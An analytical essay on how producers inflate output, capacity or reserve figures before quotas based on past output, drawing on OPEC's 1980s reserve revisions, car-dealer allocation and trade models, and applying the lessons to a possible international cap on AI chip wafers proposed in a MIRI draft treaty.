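# Inflating the baseline: how producers behave before output quotas, and what that implies for a cap on AI chip wafers

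## How quotas based on past output work, and why producers inflate the record

An AI wafer cap would be an international limit on how many AI wafers the world's chip plants may process in a year. An AI wafer is a silicon wafer made into the logic dies of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. As of early December 2026, no government is known to have opened talks on such a cap, so we can only infer how chipmakers would behave before one from their incentives and from what other industries did. Oil exporters, fishing nations, industrial firms in the European carbon market and Chinese refrigerant makers have all faced limits that tied a producer's share to its own earlier figures, and some of them had the chance to raise those figures first.

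A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a plant, called a fab, prints many chips at once before cutting them apart into dies. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips other companies have designed, as TSMC of Taiwan does for the American designer Nvidia. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technique. Its name, such as "five-nanometre", no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. High-bandwidth memory is stacked in layers and placed beside the logic die, so that data reaches the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory stacks into one working unit.

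If governments agreed on a total number of wafers, they would still need to divide it among producers, and the obvious way is by past market share. Company records already contain the figures, and nobody has to settle what a producer needs or deserves. Each producer also keeps roughly the place it had, so the big ones, whose consent matters most, have the least to complain about. Economists use the term grandfathering for giving existing producers free quotas based on their past record. The figure used to calculate a producer's quota is its baseline, and the year or years it comes from are the reference period.

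A quota based on past output is vulnerable if producers learn or guess which period will count before it ends, because they can still change their figures for that period. Raising those figures to win a larger quota is baseline gaming. When several producers do this at once through real investment or real output, they create a capacity race.

### What the draft treaty on chip production provides

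A draft treaty released in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, comes close to proposing a wafer cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its main instrument is a ban on training runs above a set amount of computation, which inspectors can only check if they know where the chips are.

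Article VI of the draft would have a technical body track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until it is installed in a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible. Paragraph 7 allows an Executive Council, at first the United States and China deciding by consensus, to "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing any country from stockpiling enough chips, or spare capacity to make them, to build superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement.

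Paragraph 7 allows a limit on production, but the article gives no figure and no rule for dividing a total among countries or companies. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement omits the production limit and describes Article VI as a choice, for each plant, between monitoring and closure. Scher and colleagues also consider a ban on all new AI chips, which would remove the need to allocate shares, but they prefer to let production continue because the chips are useful for permitted purposes. The draft sets no quotas, so whoever invoked paragraph 7 would have to work them out afterwards, and past output would be the most readily available figure to base them on.

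Other parts of the draft would shape that later bargain. It limits the number of chips rather than wafers, and its definition of an AI chip is unfinished, with the details left to an annex. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest, though they think today's are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. Taiwan would not sit on the council, even though by their account its chipmaker TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI hardware. They suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

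Article VIII would restrict research into better chip fabrication and more efficient chip designs, so a chipmaker could not freely make up for a small quota by getting more computing out of each wafer. The number of wafers would be nearly all it could bargain over, which would make a larger quota more valuable.

### The arithmetic of a share

Write bᵢ for producer i's baseline, B for the sum of all baselines, and sᵢ = bᵢ/B for the producer's share. Under a fixed cap, governments set the total C independently of the baselines, and producer i receives

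qᵢ = C × bᵢ / B.

An extra unit of baseline raises the top of that fraction, but it raises the bottom as well. The net gain from a small increase is

(C/B) × (1 − sᵢ).

The term in brackets is the other producers' combined share. A producer can gain quota only from its rivals, so one that already holds nearly all of it has little left to gain.

Suppose the cap is 100 and three producers have baselines of 80, 15 and 5, so C = B = 100. If the smallest producer adds five units to its baseline, it has 10 of the 105 total, and its quota rises from 5 to about 9.5. That gain of 4.5 comes from the other two producers. The largest loses 3.8 and the middle one loses 0.7, though neither has changed its baseline. If the largest adds five units instead, it has 85 of 105, and its quota rises from 80 to just under 81.

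| Baseline | Gain from 5 extra baseline units, fixed cap | Gain from 5 extra baseline units, proportional cap at 100% | Gain from inflating the baseline by 1%, fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 4.05 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 5 | 0.05 |

The last column shows that large producers can also have a reason to inflate their records. Five extra units would double the smallest producer's record and raise the largest producer's by about 6 percent. If padding a record by 1 percent is about equally easy for everyone, as it may be with generous bookkeeping, the largest producer in this example gains the most quota. Whether small producers gain more depends on what each unit of inflation costs them, which differs between building a new factory and padding the books.

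If every producer inflates its baseline by the same percentage under a fixed cap, the quotas don't change. Baselines of 96, 18 and 6 sum to 120, but the shares are still 80, 15 and 5 percent, and the cap is still 100.

Under a proportional cap, governments instead set the limit as a percentage k of the summed baselines, so C = k × B and each producer gets k × bᵢ. Each extra unit of baseline gives a producer of any size k more units of quota without reducing anyone else's. Suppose governments want to cut output by a fifth and set k at 80 percent. If accurate baselines total 100, the limit is 80. If every producer inflates its baseline by 20 percent, the limit is 96, a cut of only 4 percent. At 25 percent inflation, the limit is 100 and there is no cut.

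Under a fixed cap, every producer has a reason to challenge its rivals' figures, because any quota a rival gains by inflating its record reduces everyone else's. Under a proportional cap, inflated figures undermine the purpose of the agreement but don't reduce other producers' quotas, so producers can all keep quiet about each other.

Actual negotiations often fall between these two poles, because governments tend to settle the total after they have seen the baselines, and a bigger industry makes a bigger total look reasonable. If each extra baseline unit persuades them to raise the cap by an amount e, the producer's gain becomes

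(C/B) × (1 − sᵢ) + e × sᵢ.

The second term grows with the producer's share. In the example, the producer with 80 percent gains 0.2 units of quota for each unit it adds to its baseline if the cap is fixed, and 0.6 if the cap rises by half a unit for each unit added. The smallest producer's gain rises only from 0.95 to 0.975. A soft cap therefore matters most to the dominant producer, which gains little from inflating its baseline under a hard cap.

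### What the contest costs

A quota is valuable because the limit keeps supply scarce. Buyers bid the price up, and whoever has permission to produce earns the difference. That extra profit is the quota rent. Let R be the total rent over the whole life of the cap, discounted to the present. (A rent of 1 a year for ten years is worth about 6.1 today at 10 percent interest, so one good reference year can pay off many times over if the quotas last.)

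Start with a bare contest among n equal producers under a fixed cap. Each spends some amount x on raising its baseline, and the baselines consist of nothing except what this spending buys. With total spending X, a producer receives x/X of the rent, and its profit is R × x/X − x. One more unit of spending is worthwhile as long as R × (X − x)/X² is greater than 1. When all spend the same, x = X/n, and the point at which spending stops is

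X = R × (n − 1)/n.

Two producers waste half the rent this way, and four waste three quarters of it. With n producers, each still ends up with 1/n of the cap, the same share it would have had if none of them had spent anything.

Real producers already have an output before the contest begins, and this weakens the result. Let each have a genuine baseline of g, and let every unit of inflation cost c, net of whatever the extra output sells for. Now there is a threshold. Nobody inflates at all unless the first extra unit pays for itself:

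(R/B) × (1 − 1/n) > c, with B at its genuine level of n × g.

The left side is the marginal rent, which is the rent on one unit of quota multiplied by the quota that one more unit of baseline brings. If it exceeds the cost of adding that unit, each producer raises its baseline to R(n − 1)/(n²c), and total spending on inflation is R(n − 1)/n − c × n × g. Producers therefore spend at most a fraction (n − 1)/n of the rent R on inflation. Actual spending is lower than this maximum by c × n × g, which is what the genuine baselines would have cost to buy.

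For example, if four producers make 25 units each, the cap is 100, and each unit of quota carries a rent of 2, the total rent R is 200 and the marginal rent from raising a baseline is initially 1.5. If inflation costs 1 per unit, each producer raises its baseline from 25 to 37.5. Together they spend 50, and each still gets a quota of 25. If inflation costs more than 1.5 per unit, no producer inflates. Doubt about whether a cap will come also discourages inflation. If producers see a one-in-two chance of a cap, the expected marginal rent falls to 0.75, so at a cost of 1 per unit they leave their baselines alone. They begin to inflate once the chance exceeds two in three.

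With unequal producers the threshold differs from one to the next. At the same rent of 2 per unit, the first extra unit is worth 1.9 to the producer with 5 percent of the baselines, 1.7 to the one with 15 percent and only 0.4 to the one with 80 percent. At a cost of 1 the two small producers inflate while the large one stands still. Their inflation does raise the return on answering it, since they now hold more of the cap for the large producer to win back, but in this example that return never gets above 0.63 for a producer sitting at 80. It would rationally watch its share erode. (Unless the cap is soft, in which case the previous calculation applies and it has a reason of its own to expand.)

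Under a proportional cap, by contrast, each unit of inflation brings its producer k units of quota, undiluted by other producers' inflation. Each producer therefore keeps inflating until the rent on the extra quota no longer covers the cost of obtaining it. As they all do this, the total limit grows, the product becomes less scarce and the rent shrinks, so producers as a group would have been better off with honest figures and a tight limit.

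### Output, capacity, labels and claims

The cost c hides most of what matters in practice, because producers can raise a baseline in four quite different ways.

Producers can raise their real output by running extra shifts, then sell the additional goods at a discount or store them. This is expensive if the market does not want the goods and nearly free if it does. This response also does the most immediate harm to a limit on AI hardware, because the additional chips would be in data centres before the limit began.

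Producers can build real capacity, which raises their quota directly if the baseline measures what a plant could make, and indirectly if the new plant opens in time to add to output. Because capacity outlasts the reference period, a race to build it before a cap on AI chips would leave spare production capacity that a country could switch on after withdrawing. Paragraph 7 of the MIRI draft is meant to prevent this.

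A producer can inflate its record by relabelling output, without making any additional goods. If the definition of an AI chip were loose enough, a foundry that uses the same process for phone chips and AI chips could start reporting borderline products as AI wafers. (Moving a production line from phone chips to AI accelerators counts as raising output rather than relabelling, because the AI wafers are real.) How far relabelling can go depends on the definition, which Scher and colleagues leave to an annex.

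Finally, a producer can make paper claims, reporting output, capacity or reserves that it does not have. Its only risk is being caught. If an inspector would catch a false unit one time in ten and the penalty is 5, then the expected penalty, c, is 0.5, well below the marginal rent in the example above. These claims waste few resources, but they distort the shares and, under a proportional cap, the limit as well.

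The four methods leave different evidence of whether a producer inflated its baseline. A jump in reported reserves without any new drilling is easy to recognize as inflation, but a new factory is harder to interpret because a company in a growing market would have built factories anyway. In such cases, the best evidence is a surge that stops at the cutoff date, after which new output no longer counts, or a surge that similar producers outside the scheme do not share.

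### Planners, exporters, car dealers and climate negotiators

Economists first modelled a version of this problem in which producers hold output down instead of inflating it. The manager of a centrally planned factory who beat the target one year faced a higher target the next, and so had a reason not to beat it by much. This is the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman gave it a simple formal treatment in 1980, with a manager who looks many periods ahead and a fixed rule that feeds each result into the next target. Suppose the manager earns a bonus for each unit above target, and a fraction λ of any overshoot is added to the following year's target. An extra unit today earns one bonus now, then costs the manager λ of a bonus next year, λ(1 − λ) the year after, and so on. At interest rate r, the manager keeps only r/(r + λ) of the bonus, which is one sixth if interest is 10 percent and half of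 each overshoot is added to the target.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, points out that planners revise the incentive scheme itself as they learn from a firm's performance, whereas Weitzman had taken the scheme as given. The same point applies to quotas, because a producer deciding whether to inflate its record has to guess how the governments will respond to the inflated figures. The governments might change the reference period or the whole method.

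Producers who expect quotas based on past output have a reason to raise output, because a good record earns them a larger entitlement, whereas managers under the ratchet hold back because a good record brings them a heavier duty. The closest match in the literature concerns voluntary export restraints, under which an exporting country agrees to limit its shipments, usually under pressure from the importing country, and then distributes export licences among its firms. In *Domino Dumping, I*, Anderson (1992) showed that the mere possibility of such a restraint leads firms to export more than they otherwise would, because larger exports now bring more licences later. In his model, the exporting country may benefit from taxing these additional exports or from subsidising them, depending on circumstances. Enforcement against dumping, meaning sales abroad at unfairly low prices, would ordinarily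 not eliminate dumping and might increase it. The sequel, *Domino Dumping, II* (Anderson 1993), found that stricter enforcement could even make the restraint itself more likely.

*Endogenous Protection, Foreign Direct Investment and Protection-building Trade* contrasts Anderson's result with other trade models, in which the threat of protection makes exporters ship less. In those models, a surge of imports makes protection more likely, as the empirical studies the paper cites largely confirm, so an exporter may hold back to avoid provoking it. Both effects can operate at once. Which is stronger depends on whether a producer's own output changes the odds of a limit and whether the producer would lose from one. A small producer has little influence on the odds and so little reason for restraint, while a dominant one may well be the reason governments are discussing a limit. But even a dominant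 producer need not hold back if it expects the quota rent to leave it better off than open competition would.

Anderson's exporters compete in the same market, but a model of car dealers shows that gaming doesn't depend on sharing a market. Most car makers have used a system called turn-and-earn, in which a dealer earns next period's allocation of scarce models by selling cars in this one. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, gave the two dealers in their model separate territories, so that neither could take a customer from the other. The dealers still compete for scarce cars, since a car that goes to Florida cannot go to Texas.

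The model has two periods. Demand is low in the first and may be high in the second, when the manufacturer's capacity K might not suffice. In the second period the manufacturer reserves some cars for whichever dealer sold more in the first, in proportion to the lead. Let the wholesale price be w, let a be the price at which low demand dries up (on a scale where high demand dries up at 1), and let p be the probability of high demand. When capacity is neither very tight nor very loose, each dealer sells

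(a − w)/2 + (p/4) × (1 − w − K)

in the first period. The first part is what a dealer would sell if only today's profit mattered. The second is the inflation: the chance that supply will be scarce, times what another car would be worth if it were, divided by four. With a = 0.6, w = 0.3, p = 0.5 and K = 0.4, a dealer who would otherwise sell 0.15 sells 0.1875, a quarter more, and gives up about 6 percent of first-period profit to do it. In the second period each receives half the capacity, exactly as if neither had tried. Cachon and Lariviere prove that this holds generally in their model: for a given price and capacity the dealers never gain from turn-and-earn and sometimes lose, because all of them sell more merely to defend the allocation they had.

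They also find that the effect disappears in two cases. If capacity is so ample that even high demand will not exhaust it, past sales give dealers no advantage. If capacity is so tight that dealers already sell every car they can get in the first period, they cannot sell more. The second case applies to a fab running at full capacity, at least until its owner builds another. But if dealers can hold stock, tight capacity still distorts their behaviour, because they sell cars in the slack period that they would have done better to keep for the busy one.

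The analogy fails in one respect. A car maker likes turn-and-earn because it fills idle factories at the dealers' expense, whereas governments trying to restrain AI would regard the additional output as a loss. But in 4 of the 36 cases in the paper's numerical examples, the dealers are better off, because the manufacturer expects their sales to rise and so builds more capacity or cuts the wholesale price. Competition for shares under a soft cap similarly benefits the competitors when it leads whoever sets the total to raise it.

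The two-period model cannot show whether an early lead lasts. The dealer Dave Smith Motors sold 4,000 Dodge trucks a year from Kellogg, Idaho, a town of 3,000, while a Dodge dealer in the much larger city of Boise received about 720 vehicles. A dealer with few cars cannot build the sales record that would bring more cars. Lariviere and Lu (2012), in *Capacity Allocation over a Long Horizon*, extended the model over many periods and found that one retailer can emerge as the sales leader, but that a spell of extremely low demand can wipe out the lead. Turn-and-earn is a case of updating, in which later sales keep changing the record. When governments fix a baseline once, producers have no later chance to improve their record, so their output in the measured period matters more.

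The reasoning so far assumes a formula, but governments may have a reason to expand before a limit even if they never agree on a formula and simply bargain. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions that set their own climate policies now and negotiate later. Each region's payoff from the later talks is what it would get if the talks failed, plus a share of whatever the agreement adds, equal to its bargaining power.

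A lax policy today improves a region's position in several ways. It commits the region to pollute more if talks collapse. That makes collapse worse for the other region, so the first can get more in return for agreeing. Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship, and it works best for a strong bargainer. A weak bargainer gets little more from an agreement than it would without one, so it plans for having none, in which case emissions are high and early investment in clean equipment is worth less. If damage grows faster than emissions, one region's commitment to pollute also pushes the other to cut back. Delaying an agreement therefore raises emissions, even after it takes effect, above what they would have been if the regions had agreed at the start. Under some conditions, emissions end up higher than if the regions had never negotiated.

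That last finding is only a possibility. In one simple version of the model, where damage is proportional to emissions, the regions set the same early policies whether or not they expect to negotiate. How much the prospect of talks changes behavior depends on details that nobody knows for chips. The mechanism also requires each government to see the others' output as harmful to itself. The MIRI draft assumes governments would come to see large-scale AI development this way.

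Where this does apply, it gives producers more reason to build real capacity than to exaggerate what they have. A false capacity claim can win quota under a formula, but it is a poor threat against a government with satellites and good industrial intelligence. A working fab is a stronger threat because it would keep producing if the talks broke down. The length of the talks therefore matters too. MIRI expects the United States and China to approach a treaty in stages, starting with domestic tracking of AI hardware and limited sharing of information, then advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiation of binding limits. Chipmakers and their governments could build throughout these stages.

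## OPEC's reserve increases of the 1980s

The best-known suspected case of producers inflating a baseline through claims alone comes from the oil industry. Between 1984 and 1988, five members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which limits its members' output to support the price of oil, added 237 billion barrels to their reported reserves. That was more than half of what all of OPEC had reported in 1984. Many writers on oil explain the increase as a bid for larger production quotas. They are probably right in part, but there is no sign that OPEC ever adopted a rule that would have rewarded larger reserve claims, and much of the added oil seems to exist.

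Proven reserves are the oil a country can be reasonably confident of pumping from known fields at current prices and with current techniques. Each OPEC government supplies its own estimate.

### How the quotas began

OPEC's output fell from 30.9 million barrels a day in 1979 to 17.8 million in 1984, according to the CIA's *OPEC Handbook Statistical Annex* (1986). In March 1982, with prices sliding, ministers agreed on a ceiling on total output and a quota for each country. Fareed Mohamedi wrote in MERIP, a magazine on the Middle East, that ministers estimated world demand, subtracted what producers outside OPEC would supply, and bargained over how to share the rest.

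OPEC's *Annual Statistical Bulletin* (2011) lists the first quotas, which gave Iran and Iraq, then at war, 1.2 million barrels a day each. A year later Iran's quota doubled while Iraq's stayed the same. Saudi Arabia gave up a fixed quota and became the swing producer, adjusting its output to balance the market. Other members cheated, so Saudi output fell from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 4.4 million in 1984. In early 1986 the Saudis abandoned the official price to win back customers, and the average price of oil halved, from $28 a barrel in 1985 to $14.

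That October, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for a permanent reallocation of quotas. Both cabinets issued statements during the OPEC conference in Geneva, as the oil newsletter MEES reported in *Saudi and Kuwaiti Statements Call for New Quota Agreement* (1986). The Saudis wanted quotas based on criteria such as reserves and population, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Oil accord close*. A committee of experts from all 13 members cut some 23 possible criteria to about six. NZPA-Reuter's *Oil's big two want quotas up* lists them as reserves, production capacity, past production, population, domestic consumption and production costs. Each country would then hold a constant percentage of whatever ceiling ministers set.

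### A formula that members discussed but did not adopt

Later accounts disagree about what came of this. Hussain's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) says that reserves partly determined a country's quota at the time. Hussain worked in OPEC's research department until 1986, so his account deserves some weight. But records from those years suggest that OPEC was still debating the criteria. NYU Libraries' *Minutes of OPEC meetings, 1986*, an archive catalogue, lists an October paper by OPEC's Secretariat on criteria for quotas, a six-page report by a ministerial committee in December, and 67 pages of members' own proposals. MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988) reported that attempts at a "scientific" formula had failed over how much weight to give each factor. According to MEES's *OPEC Secretariat Proposal*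 (1989), the Secretariat was still making proposals that October, and suggested spare production capacity as one basis for sharing out future increases.

*OPEC's challenge* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003), by the petroleum engineer Rafael Sandrea, recounts members' objections to the criteria proposed for setting quotas. Many countries regarded their reserves as a state secret and feared that a single discovery could upset the shares. Using capacity would have favoured countries rich enough to keep idle wells, while using past production would have encouraged everyone to pump more when demand was high. Compensating members for foreign debt would have rewarded bad management. The members never agreed on criteria, and when OPEC overhauled its quotas in 1993, it reached a compromise based on historical production. The OPEC Secretariat's *OPEC production agreements* (2003) mentions another in-depth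 study of the criteria, two decades after the first quotas.

Reserves could still have influenced quotas informally. John Gault and three colleagues argued, in a study MEES reported in 1988, that the actual quotas followed an implicit logic. But OPEC's own list suggests that new reserve claims had little effect. In July 1987, July 1989 and October 1989, ministers raised the ceiling and gave every member with a quota an increase of about 5 percent, regardless of any change in its stated reserves. In early 1990 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) claimed reserves of 98.1 billion barrels and Iran 92.9 billion, yet Iran's quota was nearly three times the UAE's.

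### The size and dates of the increases

The 237 billion total comes from Hussain's figures. Transport Geography's *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, which uses US government data, dates three of the jumps later.

| Country | Increase, billion barrels (Hussain) | Year (Hussain) | Year (US data) | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 26 | 1984 | 1985 | – |
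| UAE | 64 | 1986 | – | October 1987 |
| Iran | 34 | 1986 | – | By February 1987 |
| Iraq | 28 | 1987 | 1988 | December 1987 |
| Saudi Arabia | 85 | 1988 | 1990 | – |

Most of the disagreement over dates seems to arise because compilers can list a figure under the year it describes, the year a government announced it, or the year they accepted it. The UAE's oil minister gave the new total in a speech on 27 October 1987, which MEES covered in *UAE Upgrades Recoverable Reserves to 100 Billion Barrels* (1987), but Hussain's table puts the increase in 1986. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, published its end-1988 assessment in an annual report released around the start of May 1989, according to MEES's *Saudi Aramco's Output Up 23.8% in 1988* (1989). The CIA's total for OPEC rises by only 3 billion barrels between 1983 and 1984, so its compilers had not yet included Kuwait's extra 26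 billion.

The sources also disagree about the size of Iraq's increase. The US series jumps by 53 billion barrels, from 47 to 100 billion. But Iraq's own figure had already reached 59 billion for 1982, 65 billion for 1983 and 1984, as MEES recorded in *Iraq Reaffirms Oil Reserves at 65bn Barrels*, and 72 billion for 1986. The American compilers had evidently not included these smaller increases and added them all at once. Hussain's figure of 28 billion is therefore the better measure of what Iraq changed in 1987.

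### Were the barrels real?

Saudi Arabia offers the strongest evidence for an innocent explanation. Western companies ran the Gulf's oilfields under concessions, long-term rights to find and sell a country's oil, until governments took control in the 1970s. If those companies had kept their estimates low, the state companies inherited figures that needed a large upward correction. In January 2019 the Saudi energy ministry announced that the consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton had independently certified Aramco's reserves. Their figure for the end of 2017 was about 2 billion barrels above the 260.9 billion the company had claimed, according to Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news service.

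The kingdom had by then used a figure of about 261 billion for almost three decades, according to Business Standard's *Saudi Arabia says vast oil reserves even bigger than thought*. Over the same period it was pumping roughly 3 billion barrels a year, to judge by Hussain's production figures for 1991 to 1997. More than 80 billion barrels would have left the ground since the revision, so if the 2017 figure is right, the 1988 one was hardly extravagant. (New discoveries and better recovery may have replaced much of that oil, however, and the audit cannot show what a careful geologist would have written in 1988.)

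Kuwait could attribute nearly all of its increase to South Magwa, a field found in 1984 that the US Energy Information Administration (2005) described as holding at least 25 billion barrels. Country Studies, a reference series from the US Library of Congress, reported that Western petroleum geologists generally agreed with Iraq's claim, though they were somewhat more conservative.

The UAE's increase depended heavily on the assumed recovery rate, the share of oil in the ground that can be extracted. Its minister put the oil in the ground at 200 billion barrels and the recoverable part at 100 billion, or 50 percent. The UAE's earlier reserves, about 34 billion barrels, would be 17 percent of the same oil. A government could triple its reserves by changing that percentage, without drilling a well. Iran's national oil company reported 92.85 billion barrels after "a new assessment". MEES's breakdown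 in *NIOC Puts Reassessed Oil Reserves at 93bn Barrels* (1987) includes 3.3 billion barrels of condensate, a light liquid that comes up with natural gas.

Genuine corrections do not explain the timing well. From 1976 to 1984, the state companies could already have revised the figures they inherited, but OPEC's total stayed between 434 and 450 billion barrels. Four of the five increases came in or after 1986, the year OPEC's experts put reserves on their short list. The new totals are also oddly similar. Subtracting Hussain's increases from the figures the countries kept afterward gives starting points of about 34 billion barrels for the UAE, 59 billion for Iran, 71 billion for Kuwait and 72 billion for Iraq. All four ended up between 93 and 100 billion, which would be very unlikely if geologists in each country had revised the figures independently.

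The Iran-Iraq war could explain the increases by Iran and Iraq, but not those by Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Iran announced reserves of 93 billion barrels early in 1987. On 4 October an Iraqi official put his country's reserves at 72 billion but expected them to reach 100 billion very soon, according to MEES's *Iraq May Raise Oil Reserves Estimate to 100bn Barrels* (1987). They had reached that figure by 6 December. Iraq's "probable" reserves, the less certain category, stayed at 40 billion, as MEES noted in *Proved and Probable Reserves Put at 140bn Barrels* (1987), so the extra proven oil did not come from that category. But Iran and Iraq also fought over quotas, so it is hard to tell whether Iraq wanted to outrank Iran or to get a quota as large as Iran's.

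The reported reserves then stayed the same for years, which makes them look more like negotiating positions than measurements. Hussain found that Kuwait reported 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002 while producing 7.8 billion in total. The UAE reported 98.1 billion for nine years and Iran 92.9 billion for eight. For reserves to stay unchanged, new oil would have had to replace production exactly each year.

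The most likely explanation is that both motives contributed. Governments had inherited low estimates, which left room to revise them upwards, and the quota talks gave them a reason to make the full revision then.

### Falling capacity

OPEC's production capacity fell while its reserves rose. Fereidun Fesharaki's team at the East-West Center in Honolulu toured the Middle East for the US Department of Energy and estimated that capacity had fallen from 39 million barrels a day in 1979 to about 25 million. Kuwait's had dropped from 3.3 to 1.7 million and Saudi Arabia's from 10.8 to 6.5 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979*. One oil consultant told the newspaper that the study confused the public because it followed so much news of growing reserves.

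Reserves could rise while capacity fell because reserves measure what is underground, whereas capacity depends on wells, pumps and pipelines. OPEC members had closed fields and cancelled projects because demand was weak and they were short of money. Capacity was also on the experts' short list, so a member that wanted a better case for a larger quota could have maintained its wells. Several instead let their wells decay and raised their reserve figures, which was cheaper because it took only an announcement.

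### Whether the claims paid

The shares below come from OPEC's list of quotas, which leaves out Indonesia and Gabon, so the true percentages were slightly lower.

| Share of listed quotas, percent | Nov 1984–Aug 1986 | Jan–Jun 1989 | Jan–Jul 1990 | Oct 1993–Jun 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 6.1 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| UAE | 6.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Iran | 15.7 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| Iraq | 8.2 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 1.7 |
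| Saudi Arabia | 29.7 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 34.9 |
| Other listed members | 33.9 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 29.4 |

The UAE had made the largest reserve increase relative to its starting point, but by early 1990 its share of OPEC's total quota had fallen, as had Saudi Arabia's. Kuwait's share was the same in early 1989 as before its reserve revision, and it rose only after a decision in November 1989. By then, according to MERIP, Kuwait and the UAE had been ignoring their quotas and together adding about a million barrels a day to OPEC's output. The UAE won a quota increase, to 1.5 million barrels a day, at the July 1990 meeting, where Iraq dictated much of the outcome with 30,000 troops on the Kuwaiti border.

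Iraq appears to have gained from raising its reserves, since its share of the quotas nearly doubled. But it had already demanded a quota in line with Iran's in December 1986, a year before it claimed 100 billion barrels, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Iraq scuttles Saudi bid for oil accord* (1986). Iran refused, and Iraq stayed outside the agreement and pumped as much as it chose. By August 1988 it was producing about 3 million barrels a day, and OPEC's secretary general was preparing to ask Iran to accept equal quotas, according to the Los Angeles Times's *OPEC Will Ask Iran to Let Iraq Have an Equal Quota*. From January 1989 the two quotas were identical, as they had been in 1982. The other four countries that raised their reserves held 63 percent of the quotas excluding Iraq's before the revisions and 64 percent after.

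The claims may have saved the countries that made them from losing more, but the large gains went to countries that could pump more oil. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saudi Arabia and the UAE used their spare capacity to replace the missing oil, and by late 1993 both held much larger shares than in early 1990.

### Iraq and Iran in 2010

A similar exchange happened in October 2010. Iraq raised its reserve estimate from 115 to 143 billion barrels, and within days Iran raised its estimate from 138 to 150 billion. Kuwait was reportedly going to follow with an extra 12 billion. Tippee (2010), in *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*, connected the moves to quotas. Iraq had no quota at the time, but foreign companies were about to increase its output sharply. The other members would want Iraq back under a quota and would have to make room for its extra output.

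Iraq's revision had a technical basis. The oil minister said that it covered 66 fields and included new estimates for two giants, West Qurna and Zubair, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Iraq's proven oil reserves soar by a quarter*. The revision would also have moved Iraq ahead of Iran in the world ranking, but Iran responded with an increase that restored its lead. In 2017 Iraq raised its figure to 153 billion barrels and said it would ask OPEC to adopt the number as official (Business Recorder, 2017). Iran's figure was 158 billion by then.

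### Why reserves were easy to inflate

A government that overstated its reserves was very unlikely to be caught. OPEC had no power to inspect the fields, and many members treated their geological data as secret. Production would also take decades to reveal the error. Tippee calculated that, at recent rates of output, the reserves reported before the 2010 round would last 168 years in Kuwait, 136 in Iraq and 99 in Iran. If 30 percent of Iran's reported reserves did not exist, the rest would still last 69 years.

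When overstating reserves has almost no downside, it is worth doing even if a quota formula based on reserves is unlikely. This may be why members revised their figures for a rule that never came. They also had a defensive reason, because each member's share under such a rule would depend on the others' figures. If OPEC had divided the five countries' combined quota by reserves alone, all the revisions together would have raised the UAE's share from 8 to 15 percent, left Iran's at 14 percent, and reduced the other three by two or three points each. But if Saudi Arabia alone had kept its old figure, its share would have dropped from 43 to 31 percent, so even a Saudi official who fully believed the old estimate would have had reason to look for more reserves.

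American and Canadian regulators limited output from shared oilfields long before OPEC set quotas. They relied on well tests they could verify and on the force of law. In 1931 the governor of Texas put several counties under martial law when producers ignored their limits. OPEC had no such power over sovereign states. Sandrea concluded that manipulation had made reserves useless as a basis for quotas and proposed using capacity instead. Each country would prove its capacity by producing at full rate for 30 days at least once a year. OPEC and its allies have since turned to outside audits of capacity.

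## The OPEC+ audit of production capacity

OPEC+ is an alliance of OPEC members and other oil exporters, led by Russia, that has managed output jointly since December 2016. During 2026, outside engineers estimated how much oil nearly every member could pump, and ministers planned to base the 2027 quotas on the results. The engineers and the Iraqi government ended up only 4 to 6 percent apart on Iraq's capacity, the most contested figure, but Iraq still held up the results. The UAE had already left the alliance by the time ministers put the decision off until 2027.

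### Baselines stuck in October 2018

For several years, most members' baselines were their output in October 2018. According to the energy publisher PE Media Network, ministers chose that month because members were pumping fairly freely before the first big rounds of cuts. When the largest cuts came in 2020, the baseline was retrospective, so members could no longer inflate it. But it became outdated, because output from existing oilfields falls by up to 8 percent a year without new investment. After the pandemic, many members could no longer reach their 2018 level.

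Those members could meet a quota without reducing production. PE Media Network gives the example of a country with a baseline of 2 million barrels a day that can pump only 1.8 million. If it agrees to "cut" 100,000 barrels a day, its quota is 1.9 million, so it can keep pumping at full capacity. The alliance's nominal cuts in 2020 were nearly 10 million barrels a day, but the actual cuts were much smaller.

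The UAE had the opposite problem. It had spent heavily on new capacity that a 2018 baseline did not include, and it had been complaining about this since 2021. Suppose a hypothetical country expands its capacity from 3 to 4 million barrels a day while its baseline stays at 3 million. Under a 10 percent cut, it can pump 2.7 million and must leave 1.3 million idle. If its baseline had risen with its capacity, it could pump 3.6 million and leave 0.4 million idle.

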